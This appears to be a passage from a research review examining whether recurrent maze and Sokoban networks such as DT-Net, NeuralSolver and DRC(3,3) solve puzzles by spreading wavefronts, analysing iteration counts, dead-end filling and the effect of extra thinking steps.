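Training that pushes too hard for speed can leave a network unable to solve large mazes. At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that penalizes errors more heavily at later iterations. Networks trained this way solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes in the test set. The group describes these runs as preliminary.

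The order in which outputs settle gives more direct evidence of a wavefront. In one example with a 40-bit string, the 2021 network's confidence rises in a one-dimensional wavefront, starting with the first bits and moving along the string until the last bits settle at the eleventh and final iteration. However, a string has no walls or bends, so the distance along the route equals the straight-line distance. The prefix-sum results therefore show that these networks can learn to pass information along at a steady speed, but not whether the maze solvers' speed depends on the winding route.

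### Changing the puzzle halfway through

Because recall feeds the puzzle in at every iteration, an experimenter can change the puzzle during a run and time how long the network takes to correct its answer. Bansal and colleagues let networks solve 48-bit strings for 50 iterations and then flipped one input bit. A flipped bit reverses the output at its own position and at every later one, so flipping the 10th bit changes 39 outputs, while flipping the 40th changes only 9. Recovery time increased linearly with the number of outputs that had to change.

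A correction that starts at the flipped bit and moves along the string at constant speed would produce this line. A network that recomputed the whole string from the beginning would take the same time wherever the flip was. This experiment is the paper's most direct measurement of a moving front, and it does not require comparing puzzles of different sizes.

The corresponding maze experiment moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. Networks with recall corrected their answers in very few iterations. Only the last two squares of the route had changed, so the networks must have kept the rest of their answer instead of sending a new wave along the whole route. A wave could still have produced the original answer, since a network could flood the maze once and then make small repairs. The quick recovery also fits dead-end filling, because the two abandoned squares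 may become a short dead end.

A more revealing change would be a small, local one that alters the correct output for distant squares. For example, the goal could move across a single wall into a different branch of the maze, making most of the old route wrong. The time at which the network's output for each square changed would show whether the correction spread along the corridors or through the walls.

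Bansal and colleagues also tested DT-Net on 13×13 mazes by replacing its internal state partway through with one from 50 iterations on a different maze. The network still solved essentially every maze, but it took 28.8 iterations on average, compared with 22.1 from a normal start. It took 22.5 when the state was set to zero, so the old maze's state was worse than no information. Adding random noise to the state added 3 iterations.

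This rules out the simplest versions of both flooding and dead-end filling. Plain flooding only adds flooded squares and plain dead-end filling only adds blocked ones, so either would be stuck with the marks from the first maze. DT-Net must also be able to remove marks that do not fit the current maze, so whatever method it learned includes some continual checking.

### Networks that settle reliably

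Recall made overthinking much rarer, but training was still unreliable. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) traced the problem to the size of the numbers in the internal state. In DT-Net models trained on prefix sums, most layers in the repeated block could enlarge their input. An increase that is harmless over 30 iterations can become enormous over several hundred, and the numbers sometimes grew too large for the computer to represent.

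Their solution is to make the repeated block a *contraction*. Applying the block to two different internal states for the same puzzle must bring them closer together, to at most *K* times their original distance, where *K* is less than 1. A theorem by Stefan Banach then guarantees that repeated application leads to the same final state from any starting state. The final answer can still be wrong, but the network cannot reach a stable answer and later drift away from it.

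Choosing *K* involves a trade-off that matters for wavefronts, because a difference in the internal state shrinks by at least the factor *K* in every iteration. After 200 iterations, less than a billionth of it would remain with *K* = 0.9, while as much as 82% could remain with *K* = 0.999. With *K* = 0.9, a signal that has to travel a long way would fade out before it arrived. Bear and colleagues therefore keep *K* just below 1, explaining that the filters are local and information from far away needs many iterations to accumulate.

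On 512-bit prefix sums, 28 of 30 contraction networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of 30 networks of the older design at the same small size. For mazes, Bear and colleagues had to train on 17×17 examples before testing on 33×33, because networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. Not every stable network will therefore reproduce DT-Net's success after training on such small mazes.

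Counting iterations may not require a guarantee this strong. Knutson and colleagues found that maze solvers whose internal state sometimes ends in a repeating cycle do as well on larger mazes as those whose state always settles to a fixed point.

### One layer per iteration

*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) uses one convolutional layer per iteration instead of five, within a recurrent block that can store information and selectively overwrite it (a convolutional LSTM). This lowers the speed limit to one pixel per iteration. Esteves, Vasco and Melo say the network needs five times as many iterations as the five-layer design to compensate, as the speed limit predicts. Because the amount of computation in an iteration varies between networks, their iteration counts are comparable only after conversion to layers or pixels.

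After training on 9×9 mazes, NeuralSolver solved 100% of 59×59 mazes in all ten training runs. It had less than a tenth of DT-Net's parameters and showed no sign of overthinking. When Esteves and colleagues retrained the DT-Net design ten times, it averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Nearly all of those runs probably did well, and about one failed badly.

NeuralSolver's slow speed allows a sharper test. It ran for 1,000 iterations on the 59×59 mazes, which have two pixels per square. Moving one pixel per iteration, a wave confined to open pixels could cover about 500 squares of route, or somewhat more if it cut corners. The longest route that fits in a 59×59 maze has 1,798 moves. If the test set contained routes much longer than 500 moves, NeuralSolver solved them faster than a wave could have travelled along them. Measuring the routes in the test mazes would check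 this. The paper's pictures suggest that the network begins at the dead ends, in which case long routes need not take it longer.

The pictures come from variants of the tasks in which the network only has to choose the next move. They mark the squares whose internal state has reached its final value. In the mazes, the network's move becomes correct only after the state around the player's square has settled. In an empty room, a signal spreads outward from the goal in a rounded shape, and the network's choice changes when the signal reaches the player.

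The empty room also shows that iteration counts don't always measure distance. The network initially chooses to move up. If the goal is below the player, that answer stays wrong until the signal arrives, so the iteration count measures the distance. But the answer is right from the start if the goal is above the player, so the count doesn't depend on distance even though the network is doing the same computation. A network that has to draw a whole route is much less likely to be right by default than one that picks from four moves.

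### Iterations against route length at one maze size

No study appears to have plotted the number of iterations a maze solver needs against solution length at a fixed maze size. The papers on DT-Net and its successors report the share of mazes solved at each size, not the number of iterations each maze took. Such a plot would be the most direct form of the test for these networks, and the mazes and the trained DT-Net are public.

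The closest result comes from research on human vision. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) developed a measure of a network's "reaction time" to compare with people's. They trained a recurrent convolutional network to answer yes-or-no questions and output its uncertainty at each time step. Their measure adds up the uncertainty over the whole run, so it is higher when uncertainty lasts longer.

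In one task, the network received fixed-size images of object outlines and had to determine whether two dots lay on the same object. Activity began at each dot and gradually filled the object. The measure rose with the distance between the dots, but it also varied with direction when one dot stayed fixed and the other moved around it.

This is good evidence that a recurrent convolutional network can learn to spread information gradually through a connected region, and that its uncertainty lasts longer when the information has further to go. It does not separate route length from straight-line distance, because the two usually grow together inside an open shape. It is also weaker evidence about DT-Net. The network of Goetschalckx and colleagues has a different design, inspired by the visual cortex, and it only had to determine whether two dots were on the same object, a task naturally suited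 to flooding. Summed uncertainty also can't be converted into iterations, because slight uncertainty over 40 steps can give the same total as high uncertainty over 10. The measure therefore can't be used to calculate a speed in squares per iteration.

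## What the small-maze network computes: dead-end filling

The best evidence suggests that DT-Net solves mazes by dead-end filling, which works from the tips of the dead ends back towards the route. DT-Net does need more iterations on larger mazes, as a network flooding outward from the start would. Its behaviour matches dead-end filling closely but not perfectly, and it fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve.

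### One large maze, iteration by iteration

Plotting a network's output after every iteration shows the order in which it settles the squares. A network of DT-Net's design, trained on 9×9 mazes and run on a single 33×33 maze for 40 iterations, appears to follow this rule:

1. Mark the tip of every dead end (an open square with walls on three sides) as negative, meaning off the route. Mark the start and goal as positive.
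2. In each iteration, spread the marks along the corridors, as in flood fill.
3. Where corridors meet, leave the junction unmarked until marks have arrived along all but one of them. If they are all negative, mark the junction negative. If one is positive, mark it positive.
4. Carry the junction's mark on into the remaining corridor.

In a maze without loops, this rule can't get stuck, because the unmarked cells always include a tip that the rule can mark next. The negative marks do the same job as dead-end filling. They also advance as wavefronts, but there are many wavefronts, and they start at the dead ends.

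The positive marks affect the iteration count. Textbook dead-end filling needs no rounds on the serpentine. But if a square joins the route only when a positive mark reaches it, the marks from S and G need 24 rounds to meet in the middle, the same number as a flood from both ends.

Side branches can add waiting time. Suppose a 16-move route has one side branch, 12 squares deep, that leaves the route two moves from the start. The positive mark from the start reaches the junction almost immediately but cannot pass until round 12, when the negative mark has come down the branch. By then the mark from the goal has covered most of the route, which is complete in round 13 instead of the 8 rounds it would take without the branch. A network following this rule could therefore need more iterations for longer routes and for deeper branches, so an iteration count that rises with route length would not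 rule out such a network.

This rule comes from inspecting one maze by eye, and it describes the output without showing how the network stores the marks. The behaviour of another network, NeuralSolver, supports it, though. In one of the mazes that Esteves and colleagues pictured, the squares whose state was still unsettled at iteration 90 formed the route between the player and the goal, so the dead ends had settled first. The squares near the player settled last, whereas a flood from the player would reach them first.

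The 2021 network from Schwarzschild and colleagues shows candidate routes in its early output. These look more like an outward search than dead-end filling, but dead-end filling could also produce them if the network displays every square it has not yet ruled out.

Dead-end filling is technically a *learned optimizer*, a procedure learned in training that searches for a way to achieve a goal. It can connect any two squares of any loop-free maze, but it can't handle any other kind of goal, so it is of little use for studying more capable optimizers.

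### Mazes with loops

A loop-free maze has one correct answer, so any two methods that solve it will agree. Telling methods apart by their answers requires mazes that at least one of them gets wrong. Dead-end filling fails on loops because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours. The maze below has a 4-move route along the top and a loop attached below it.

```
S...G
##.##
.....
.###.
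.....
```

A flood from S reaches G in 4 steps, and tracing back gives the route. Dead-end filling has no dead ends to block, so it returns all 18 open squares no matter how many rounds it runs. A wall on the second square of the bottom row would break the ring, and dead-end filling would then block every open square below the route in 8 rounds.

Knutson and colleagues added loops to ordinary mazes by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability, called *percolation*. They scored an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid path. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as percolation rose above zero. Its answers kept the loops, as dead-end filling does, and running it beyond 30 iterations did not change its answers.

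These errors are more informative than DT-Net's successes because a network that flooded the maze and traced back a shortest route would have returned a single path, whether or not the maze had loops. Dead-end filling explains the wrong answers. It also explains why extra iterations don't correct them, since there are no dead ends left to fill.

The 98.8% agreement between DT-Net and dead-end filling counts only exact matches, so when dead-end filling failed on a maze, DT-Net had to produce the same wrong answer to count as agreeing. Agreement was nearly perfect across the maze sizes and percolation values tested, so loop-free mazes do not explain it. Dead-end filling always solves those mazes, so a match on one shows only that DT-Net solved it too.

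The result also suggests that DT-Net's goal misgeneralization consists of learning to remove dead ends rather than to find the shortest route. Training on loop-free mazes doesn't distinguish the two, because removing the dead ends from such a maze leaves only the shortest route.

Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling. They distinguish this from a stronger match, in which the network's intermediate states also follow the algorithm's, and cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and others, for some evidence of the stronger match. Matching answers alone would not justify predicting DT-Net's iteration count from the depth of a maze's branches, because a network can reach the same answer in a different number of steps.

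### Starts that are not dead ends

In every maze in DT-Net's training set, the start had exactly one open neighbour. Dead-end filling doesn't need this, because it never fills the start, wherever it is.

DT-Net depends on the start being a dead end. With dead-end starts, Knutson and colleagues ran the network on 100 mazes at each size from 9×9 to 99×99, in steps of 10, and it solved all of them within 3,000 iterations. They then placed the start at random, so that it could have several open neighbours. Accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not restore it. Accuracy was lower the more open neighbours the start had.

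The share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes got larger, which suggests a fault near the start, where a large maze looks much like a small one. An error that accumulated along the route would cause more failures in large mazes. The wrong pixels are often at the start or right next to it, although some answers are missing large pieces of the route.

The marking rule may explain this. When the start is a dead end, the corridor to the first junction is always part of the route, so positive marks can safely spread along it. When the start is in the middle of a corridor, positive marks spread both ways. One direction is usually wrong, and negative marks from the dead end then have to override the positive ones. This conflict never occurred at the start position in training. The explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't obviously account for the missing pieces of route.

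Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately, and they claim that it emulates the algorithm only for mazes with dead-end starts. With other starts, DT-Net's agreement with dead-end filling must be much lower, at least on small loop-free mazes, because dead-end filling solves all of them and DT-Net solves 72%.

### A network that stops improving

Knutson and colleagues ran the same tests on PI-Net, a maze solver that Anil, Pokle and colleagues introduced in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). PI-Net is an *implicit network*. It searches for a *fixed point*, an internal state that its repeated block leaves unchanged, and computes its answer from that state.

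PI-Net's answers resemble those of dead-end filling but with stretches of corridor missing, so the two seldom match exactly. PI-Net handled starts that were not dead ends better than DT-Net did, solving 94% of 9×9 mazes, but it did worse on large mazes. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes and fell above 59×59. At every size, accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, so Knutson and colleagues infer that PI-Net had converged by iteration 1,000. If so, it had converged to a wrong answer on the mazes it failed, and more iterations would not have helped.

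DT-Net on looped mazes and PI-Net on large ones both stop improving while many of their answers are still wrong, so an accuracy curve that levels off does not show that a network has had enough iterations to solve its mazes. Mazes that a network never solves have no iteration count, and a plot of iterations against route length would have to leave them out.

PI-Net's iterations also differ from DT-Net's. PI-Net searches for the fixed point with Broyden's method, which chooses each step using a record of earlier steps across the whole grid. Each iteration is therefore not purely local, so the number of iterations cannot be converted into a wave speed.

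The size of the record also affects accuracy. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze with a limit of 40, the setting Knutson and colleagues found in the original code. They raised the limit to 1,000. Accuracy stopped changing by iteration 1,000, so the limit may also have contributed to that plateau.

### Internal states that never settle

PI-Net's internal state settled to a fixed point on every maze that Knutson and colleagues examined, but DT-Net's usually did not. They ran DT-Net for 3,000 iterations on 100 loop-free mazes of each size, then studied its state over the next 400. On 9×9 mazes, the state had settled in 15 cases. In 79 others it was in a *two-point cycle*, switching between two states at every iteration. At the five sizes they list from 19×19 to 59×59, the state never settled, and it was in a two-point cycle on 88 to 100 of the 100 mazes at each size.

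Two-point cycles defeat a common stopping rule. Many programs measure how far the internal state *u* moved in the latest iteration,

*r*ⱼ = ‖*u*ⱼ₊₁ − *u*ⱼ‖,

and stop when this distance falls below a small tolerance. If the state alternates between two points A and B, then *r*ⱼ equals the distance from A to B at every iteration. It never shrinks, so the program never stops.

Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect a two-point cycle. It would miss a rarer pattern that Knutson and colleagues call a two-loop cycle, in which the state alternates between two loops while moving around them.

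None of this harmed the answers, because the output layers map many internal states to the same picture, and training scores only the picture. The cycles are therefore not evidence that the network is still solving the maze. They are another way the network differs from textbook dead-end filling, which stops changing once it has removed the last dead end.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

If DT-Net learned dead-end filling because its training mazes had no loops, adding loops should push it towards another method. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes with various percolation values. They also trained IT-Net, a simpler implicit network of their own, and an ordinary network fixed at 30 layers on these mazes.

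Training on mazes with 1% percolation produced a surprising jump in accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened to make a loop, so at 1% about 15% of the training mazes would contain a loop. Knutson and colleagues suggest that even this small share may have led DT-Net to learn a different class of algorithm that can handle loops.

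As the training percolation rose, overall accuracy improved, but the networks got worse at generalizing to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Small training mazes also rarely contain many loops at once. At 1% percolation, a 33×33 maze has 256 walls that might open and contains a loop about 92% of the time, often more than one.

DT-Net and IT-Net performed about equally well after the same training, so the training mazes seem to matter more than the architecture. But among the networks trained on mazes without loops, IT-Net did best on mazes with loops. In one such maze, it returned a valid path of length 11 where the shortest was 8. Dead-end filling would not make this error, because it would have kept the whole loop.

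The retrained DT-Net would be a good subject for the iteration test. If it had switched to flooding and tracing, the number of iterations it needs should grow with route length and not depend on the depth of side branches off the route. Knutson and colleagues report accuracy for these networks but not how many iterations each maze needed. They could not match the answers to any known algorithm, and they found no clear pattern in the failures except that accuracy declined as test mazes became less like the training mazes.

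### When each pixel reaches its answer

Zhou and colleagues measured per-pixel timings in the original DT-Net on 32 mazes of each size. The timings averaged 6.2 iterations at 9×9 and 19.7 at 33×33. Whole mazes took much longer, because every pixel must be correct for the answer to be right. The network had all 32 small mazes right only from iteration 25 onward.

The larger mazes show a wider gap. When Zhou and colleagues froze the entire internal state at iteration 30, the network solved none of the 32 mazes of size 33×33. A frozen state always gives the same output, so the network cannot have finished any of them by iteration 30, even though the average pixel had its final answer by iteration 20. Without the freeze, the network solved 19 of them by iteration 120.

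When Zhou and colleagues instead froze each pixel separately, the result depended on how long they waited after its answer had settled. The table shows how many of the 32 mazes the network had solved at iteration 120.

| Delay before freezing a pixel | 9×9 mazes | 33×33 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 iteration | 3 | 0 |
| 2 iterations | 28 | 2 |
| 4 iterations | 32 | 18 |
| Never frozen | 32 | 19 |

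Textbook dead-end filling would still work if each square were frozen as soon as its answer was final, because a blocked square stays blocked and its neighbours' updates depend only on whether it is blocked. In DT-Net, a pixel's state evidently has to keep changing for a few iterations after its answer is final.

Part of the delay may come from the output layers, which use 3×3 filters. The answer at a pixel therefore depends partly on neighboring states and can be right before the pixel's own state is ready. Freezing a pixel's state also does not completely fix its answer. At 9×9, 2.9% of the pixels frozen without delay later changed answer. Zhou and colleagues did not identify what changes during the extra iterations.

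Another possible cause is that some pixels have the right answer by default. If the network marks a dead-end square as off the route from the start, its answer counts as final almost immediately, and freezing the square then would block later signals from passing through it. With a four-iteration delay, however, the network solved 18 of the larger mazes, nearly as many as without freezing. In those mazes, signals that arrive much later cannot depend on squares frozen early.

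Erasing the state does much less harm than freezing it. DT-Net recovered when Bansal and colleagues set its whole state to zero. The network can recompute an erased pixel from the maze and the surrounding pixels, but it cannot update a frozen one.

The timings do not show whether route length or branch depth determines how long DT-Net takes. Both increase between 9×9 and 33×33 mazes, and an average over all pixels mixes walls, route squares and dead ends. The delay between an answer and a reusable state also makes the timings harder to interpret. If a signal has to pause at every pixel it crosses, the wave moves more slowly than the number of layers allows, whichever direction it travels.

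The order in which pixels settle would reveal more than the average. In dead-end filling, the tip of a side branch settles first and the square next to the route settles last. A flood from the start enters the branch at the route and reaches the tip last. Sorting the pixels in each dead end by their distance from the tip would distinguish the two, using the kind of recording Zhou and colleagues have already made. As a second check, if the marking rule is right, a junction on the route close to the start should settle late when a deep branch joins there and early when the branch is shallow.

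## Extra thinking steps for a Sokoban agent

An experimenter can let a maze solver run for as long as they like before reading its answer, but a Sokoban agent has to act while it is still computing, and one bad move can make the level unsolvable. Researchers have tested whether a Sokoban agent plays better when they make it wait before its first move. They have also checked whether levels with longer solutions need a longer wait, as expected if the agent computes a wavefront.

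### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, as *PACE* (2026), a paper on the timing of an agent's decisions, points out. The level is then lost unless that corner is a target. Other pushes that lose the level are harder to spot. A box against an outer wall can only slide along it, and a box on a target can block the way for the next one.

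Flooding the squares can't solve Sokoban the way it solves a maze, because a Sokoban position includes the boxes as well as the player. An empty 8×8 area has 64 places for a lone player, but about 38 million arrangements of a player and four boxes. A wave over the squares could find parts of a solution, such as one box's route to a target or the player's walk to the next box, but something else would have to combine them.

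In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on computer-generated levels, which they released publicly as Boxoban. Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, leaving an 8×8 playable area. The collection has three sets.

| Set | Number of levels | How Guez and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
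| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing | Straight from the level generator |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for testing | A weaker agent failed ten times |
| Hard | 3,332 | A stronger agent failed ten times |

The weaker agent solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, but its memory was blank at the start of every move, so it couldn't continue a computation from one move to the next. The medium set therefore has a larger share of levels where continuing a computation should help.

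The rewards come from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017). The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points at each step. Guez and colleagues list this penalty as 0.01, although they say they follow the same scheme. A level ends after 120 steps if the agent has not solved it.

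This scheme can encourage greedy play because the agent gets the point for the first box immediately, while the 10 points for finishing come much later and training discounts future rewards by 3% per step. Even 30 steps ahead, though, the 10 points are worth about 4, still much more than the single point. An agent that strands one box by hurrying another onto its target therefore reduces its own total discounted reward.

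### Inside DRC(3,3)

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The first 3 in DRC(3,3) is the number of convolutional LSTM layers, and the second is the number of ticks, or passes through those layers, per environment step. At each environment step, the agent does the following:

1. Two convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square.
2. The three LSTM layers process the grid in order. Each layer reads this encoded board, its own state from the previous tick and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it, so it reads the top layer's output from the previous tick.
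3. The agent repeats the second stage twice more, for three ticks in total.
4. A small fully connected network reads the top layer's output for the whole board. It gives a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

The LSTM layers keep their state between environment steps, so showing the agent the same board again lets it continue its computation instead of repeating it.

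Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. For each of the layer's 32 channels (one number per square), the network calculates the average and the maximum over all squares, mixes these values and passes the result to every square at the next tick. This *pool-and-inject* connection sends information across the board in one tick, but the average and maximum don't preserve where a value came from, so they are of little use for tracing a route. When Guez and colleagues removed the connection, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same success rate.

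In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) count nine layers of sequential computation per environment step, because the network applies three layers three times. Each layer has 3×3 filters, so information can move nine squares in any direction per environment step. Any two squares in the 8×8 area are at most seven rows and seven columns apart. Every square can therefore influence every other before the agent's first move, even without the pooling, so extra thinking steps can't help by enlarging the receptive field.

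Extra thinking steps could still help a wave that has to follow the open squares. If such a wave moved one square per layer, it would cover nine squares of the route per environment step.

### Forcing the agent to wait

Guez and colleagues gave trained agents more time by replacing their first moves with actions that did nothing, for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%. An LSTM without a grid-shaped state did not show this improvement.

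They did not report the same test on the other two sets. Thinking steps can only help on levels the agent would otherwise fail. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered levels without them, so the extra steps could add almost nothing there. A comparison of gains across difficulty levels has to allow for this.

Guez and colleagues also compared DRC(3,3) with other architectures on unfiltered levels, after a billion training steps. DRC(3,3), with 2 million parameters, solved 99% of the levels, while an ordinary deep network with 52 million parameters solved 96%. An LSTM without a grid, which like DRC(3,3) had three layers repeated three times, solved 74%.

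A value iteration network, which has a wave of values built into its layers, solved only 56% of Sokoban levels. The same kind of network solved 97% of navigation problems on a 32×32 grid, where the agent only has to walk to a goal. We would expect this gap if a wave over squares is enough for walking but not for arranging boxes. But the Sokoban network was also tiny, with about 62,500 parameters, so its low score could also be due to its size.

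Repeating the same layers matters less than the total number of layers. DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and applies each once, learned more slowly at first but finished close to DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels. When both were trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. One layer repeated nine times was less effective. The maze networks with and without shared weights showed a similar pattern.

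### Six thinking steps

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own DRC(3,3), trained for 2 billion environment steps on unfiltered levels. Without thinking steps, it solved 76.6% of medium levels. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps.

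The total hides changes in both directions. The table compares the agent's results with six thinking steps and with none.

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without them | 6.87% |
| Failed, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
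| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With extra thinking steps, the agent therefore solved about 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed about 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. It also needed fewer moves on many levels that it could solve either way. In one level, the thinking steps let it go straight to the first box instead of walking back and forth several times before pushing anything. In another, they led it to start with the wrong box and walk back, which made the solution longer.

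In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that another DRC(3,3), which they trained separately, also solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run.

The levelling-off after six steps gives a rough idea of how fast a wave might move. With six thinking steps, the agent runs seven environment steps' worth of computation, or 63 layers, before it moves. At one square per layer, a wave could follow any route that visits no square twice, since such a route on 64 squares has at most 63 moves. The median solution in the unfiltered training set has only 30 moves, which a wave at that speed would cover in four environment steps even if it had to follow the whole solution. If a wave explains the gain, it probably moves more slowly than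 the layers allow or has to sweep the board more than once.

### Longer solutions and A\* search

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them. Levels first solved after more steps had longer optimal solutions on average, which is the result closest to the wavefront prediction.

They calculated the optimal solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly expands the most promising one by working out every position one move away. It judges each position by adding the moves made so far to an estimate of the moves remaining. The estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Some levels took a few seconds to solve and others up to 15 minutes.

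The number of positions that A\* expanded did not predict how many thinking steps the agent needed. If the agent examined positions one at a time in a similar order, it should have needed more steps on levels where A\* expanded more positions. But a wave's running time depends on distance, not on how many alternatives it passes.

A wave would therefore produce a link with solution length but not with A\* expansions, but so would many other parallel methods. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the agent may still be searching, but with different rules of thumb from A\*. The number of A\* expansions depends heavily on the algorithm's distance estimate, so a level where that estimate is misleading can take A\* a very long time and still be easy for an agent that has learned to recognize the trap.

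### Avoiding greedy pushes

Extra thinking also changes what the agent does first. On levels that it solved only with six thinking steps, the agent without those steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average over all levels. With the thinking steps, it did not make this mistake.

In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), their summary of the work, Taufeeque and colleagues add that on these levels the thinking steps led the agent to place each of the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier. The delays support their explanation that thinking makes the agent less greedy. The earlier fourth box is weaker evidence because the comparison covers only levels that the agent failed to finish without thinking.

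A wave could produce this effect. Suppose the nearest box has a short route to a target, but pushing it there blocks another box whose route is long. The wave would complete the short route first. If the agent acted then, it would miss the conflict, while a few more steps would let the wave complete the long route in time to change the decision. But any method that gradually improves a rough plan would also make fewer hasty mistakes with more time.

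The greedy pushes also make the thinking-step count closer to the time the agent needs to get one early decision right than to the time it needs to find a whole solution. The agent rescues a level as soon as it avoids the fatal push, when the rest of its plan may be far from complete. It can keep computing while it walks.

### When the gain appears in training

At many points during training, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight thinking steps raised the agent's success rate compared with none. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million environment steps, or 3.5% of the training run. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

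Bush and colleagues found that their agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps at around the same point in training as its internal plans appeared. This timing makes it more likely that the extra steps improve a plan, rather than help in an unrelated way, such as by letting the LSTM layers settle after starting from a blank state.

The decline on medium levels may simply be because the agent fails fewer of them as training progresses. Without thinking steps, its failure rate on these levels fell from 52% after 100 million training steps to 23% at the end. Even if thinking steps still fixed the same share of failures, the gain in percentage points would shrink by more than half. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learns when to take its time on medium levels, which it can do by walking in circles. That would make the forced thinking steps less useful. Reporting the share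 of failures fixed at each point in training would separate the two explanations.

### Does the link with length point to a wavefront?

The link between thinking time and solution length is weaker evidence for a wave than it first appears, partly because total length is the wrong distance to measure. A Sokoban solution moves several boxes one after another, but a network can work on all of their routes at the same time, and Bush and colleagues found signs that theirs does. If a 40-move solution consists of four walks and four pushes of five squares each, a wave that handled them in parallel would need time for only five squares. If another 40-move solution has one box to push 20 squares, the wave would need about four times as long.

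Longer solutions also tend to be harder in other ways. In Sokoban generally, they often involve more boxes, as *PACE* notes. Boxoban removes that difference by giving every level four boxes, and its generator never leaves a box on a target at the start, so the agent has to move all of them. Other differences remain. Racanière and colleagues' generator starts from a solved level and pulls the boxes away from their targets. Of the arrangements it reaches, it keeps the one with the highest score:

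score = (number of switches between boxes) × (total distance between the boxes' first and last positions)

A Boxoban solution may be long because boxes travel far, because the player keeps switching between boxes, or both. Only the first would make a wave along a single box's route take longer. Long solutions also give the agent more turns to work out and more chances to trap a box.

Sorting levels by when the agent first solves them creates a further problem, because each number of thinking steps is in effect another attempt at the level. Changing the number of steps changes what the agent does even where it doesn't improve the agent's play, as suggested by the 2.23% of levels that the agent solved without extra steps but failed with them. If such accidental changes helped as often as they hurt, they would account for about a third of the newly solved levels. An agent that succeeds by luck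 needs more attempts on hard levels than on easy ones, so the levels first solved late would be harder, and therefore longer, even if thinking had no effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the smaller agent DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, also solved more levels with thinking steps. But the levels it solved only after more thinking were not longer than the rest. This result counts somewhat against the explanation by repeated attempts, which should have produced a trend in both agents. It doesn't clearly support a wave either. At one layer per environment step, six thinking steps would carry a wave only six squares further, so a trend might be too small to see. The smaller agent may also fail on long levels however much time it has. And its receptive field does not cover the board in one step, so some of its gain may come from using information from more of the board.

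The agent can also compute while it walks. If the first box is ten squares away, the agent gets about nine more environment steps on the way there, without losing any options, so a level that needs no thinking steps may still need plenty of computation. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-layer and a four-layer Sokoban agent, each of which went through its layers only once per environment step. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and performed almost equally well. It would be better to count every step, waiting or walking, from when the agent first sees the board to its first push that it cannot undo.

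Results on larger boards are mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their trained agent to play on boards of other sizes and tested it with up to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. On most collections of levels, two to four steps helped and more did not. The exception was a level from the XSokoban collection, which the agent solved only with 128 thinking steps. The largest board it solved in that collection measured 13×19 squares, and a wave at full speed could cover such a board in 28 environment steps. Unless the agent solved the level by luck, a single fast sweep can't explain why it needed 128 thinking steps. On another level, the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more, like the maze solvers that lost correct answers by running too long.

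### A controlled set of levels

Separating distance from difficulty requires levels that differ only in how far information has to travel. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a very simple set of such levels to test language models. Each level is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. The levels differ only in the corridor's orientation and its length, which ranges from 5 to 100 squares.

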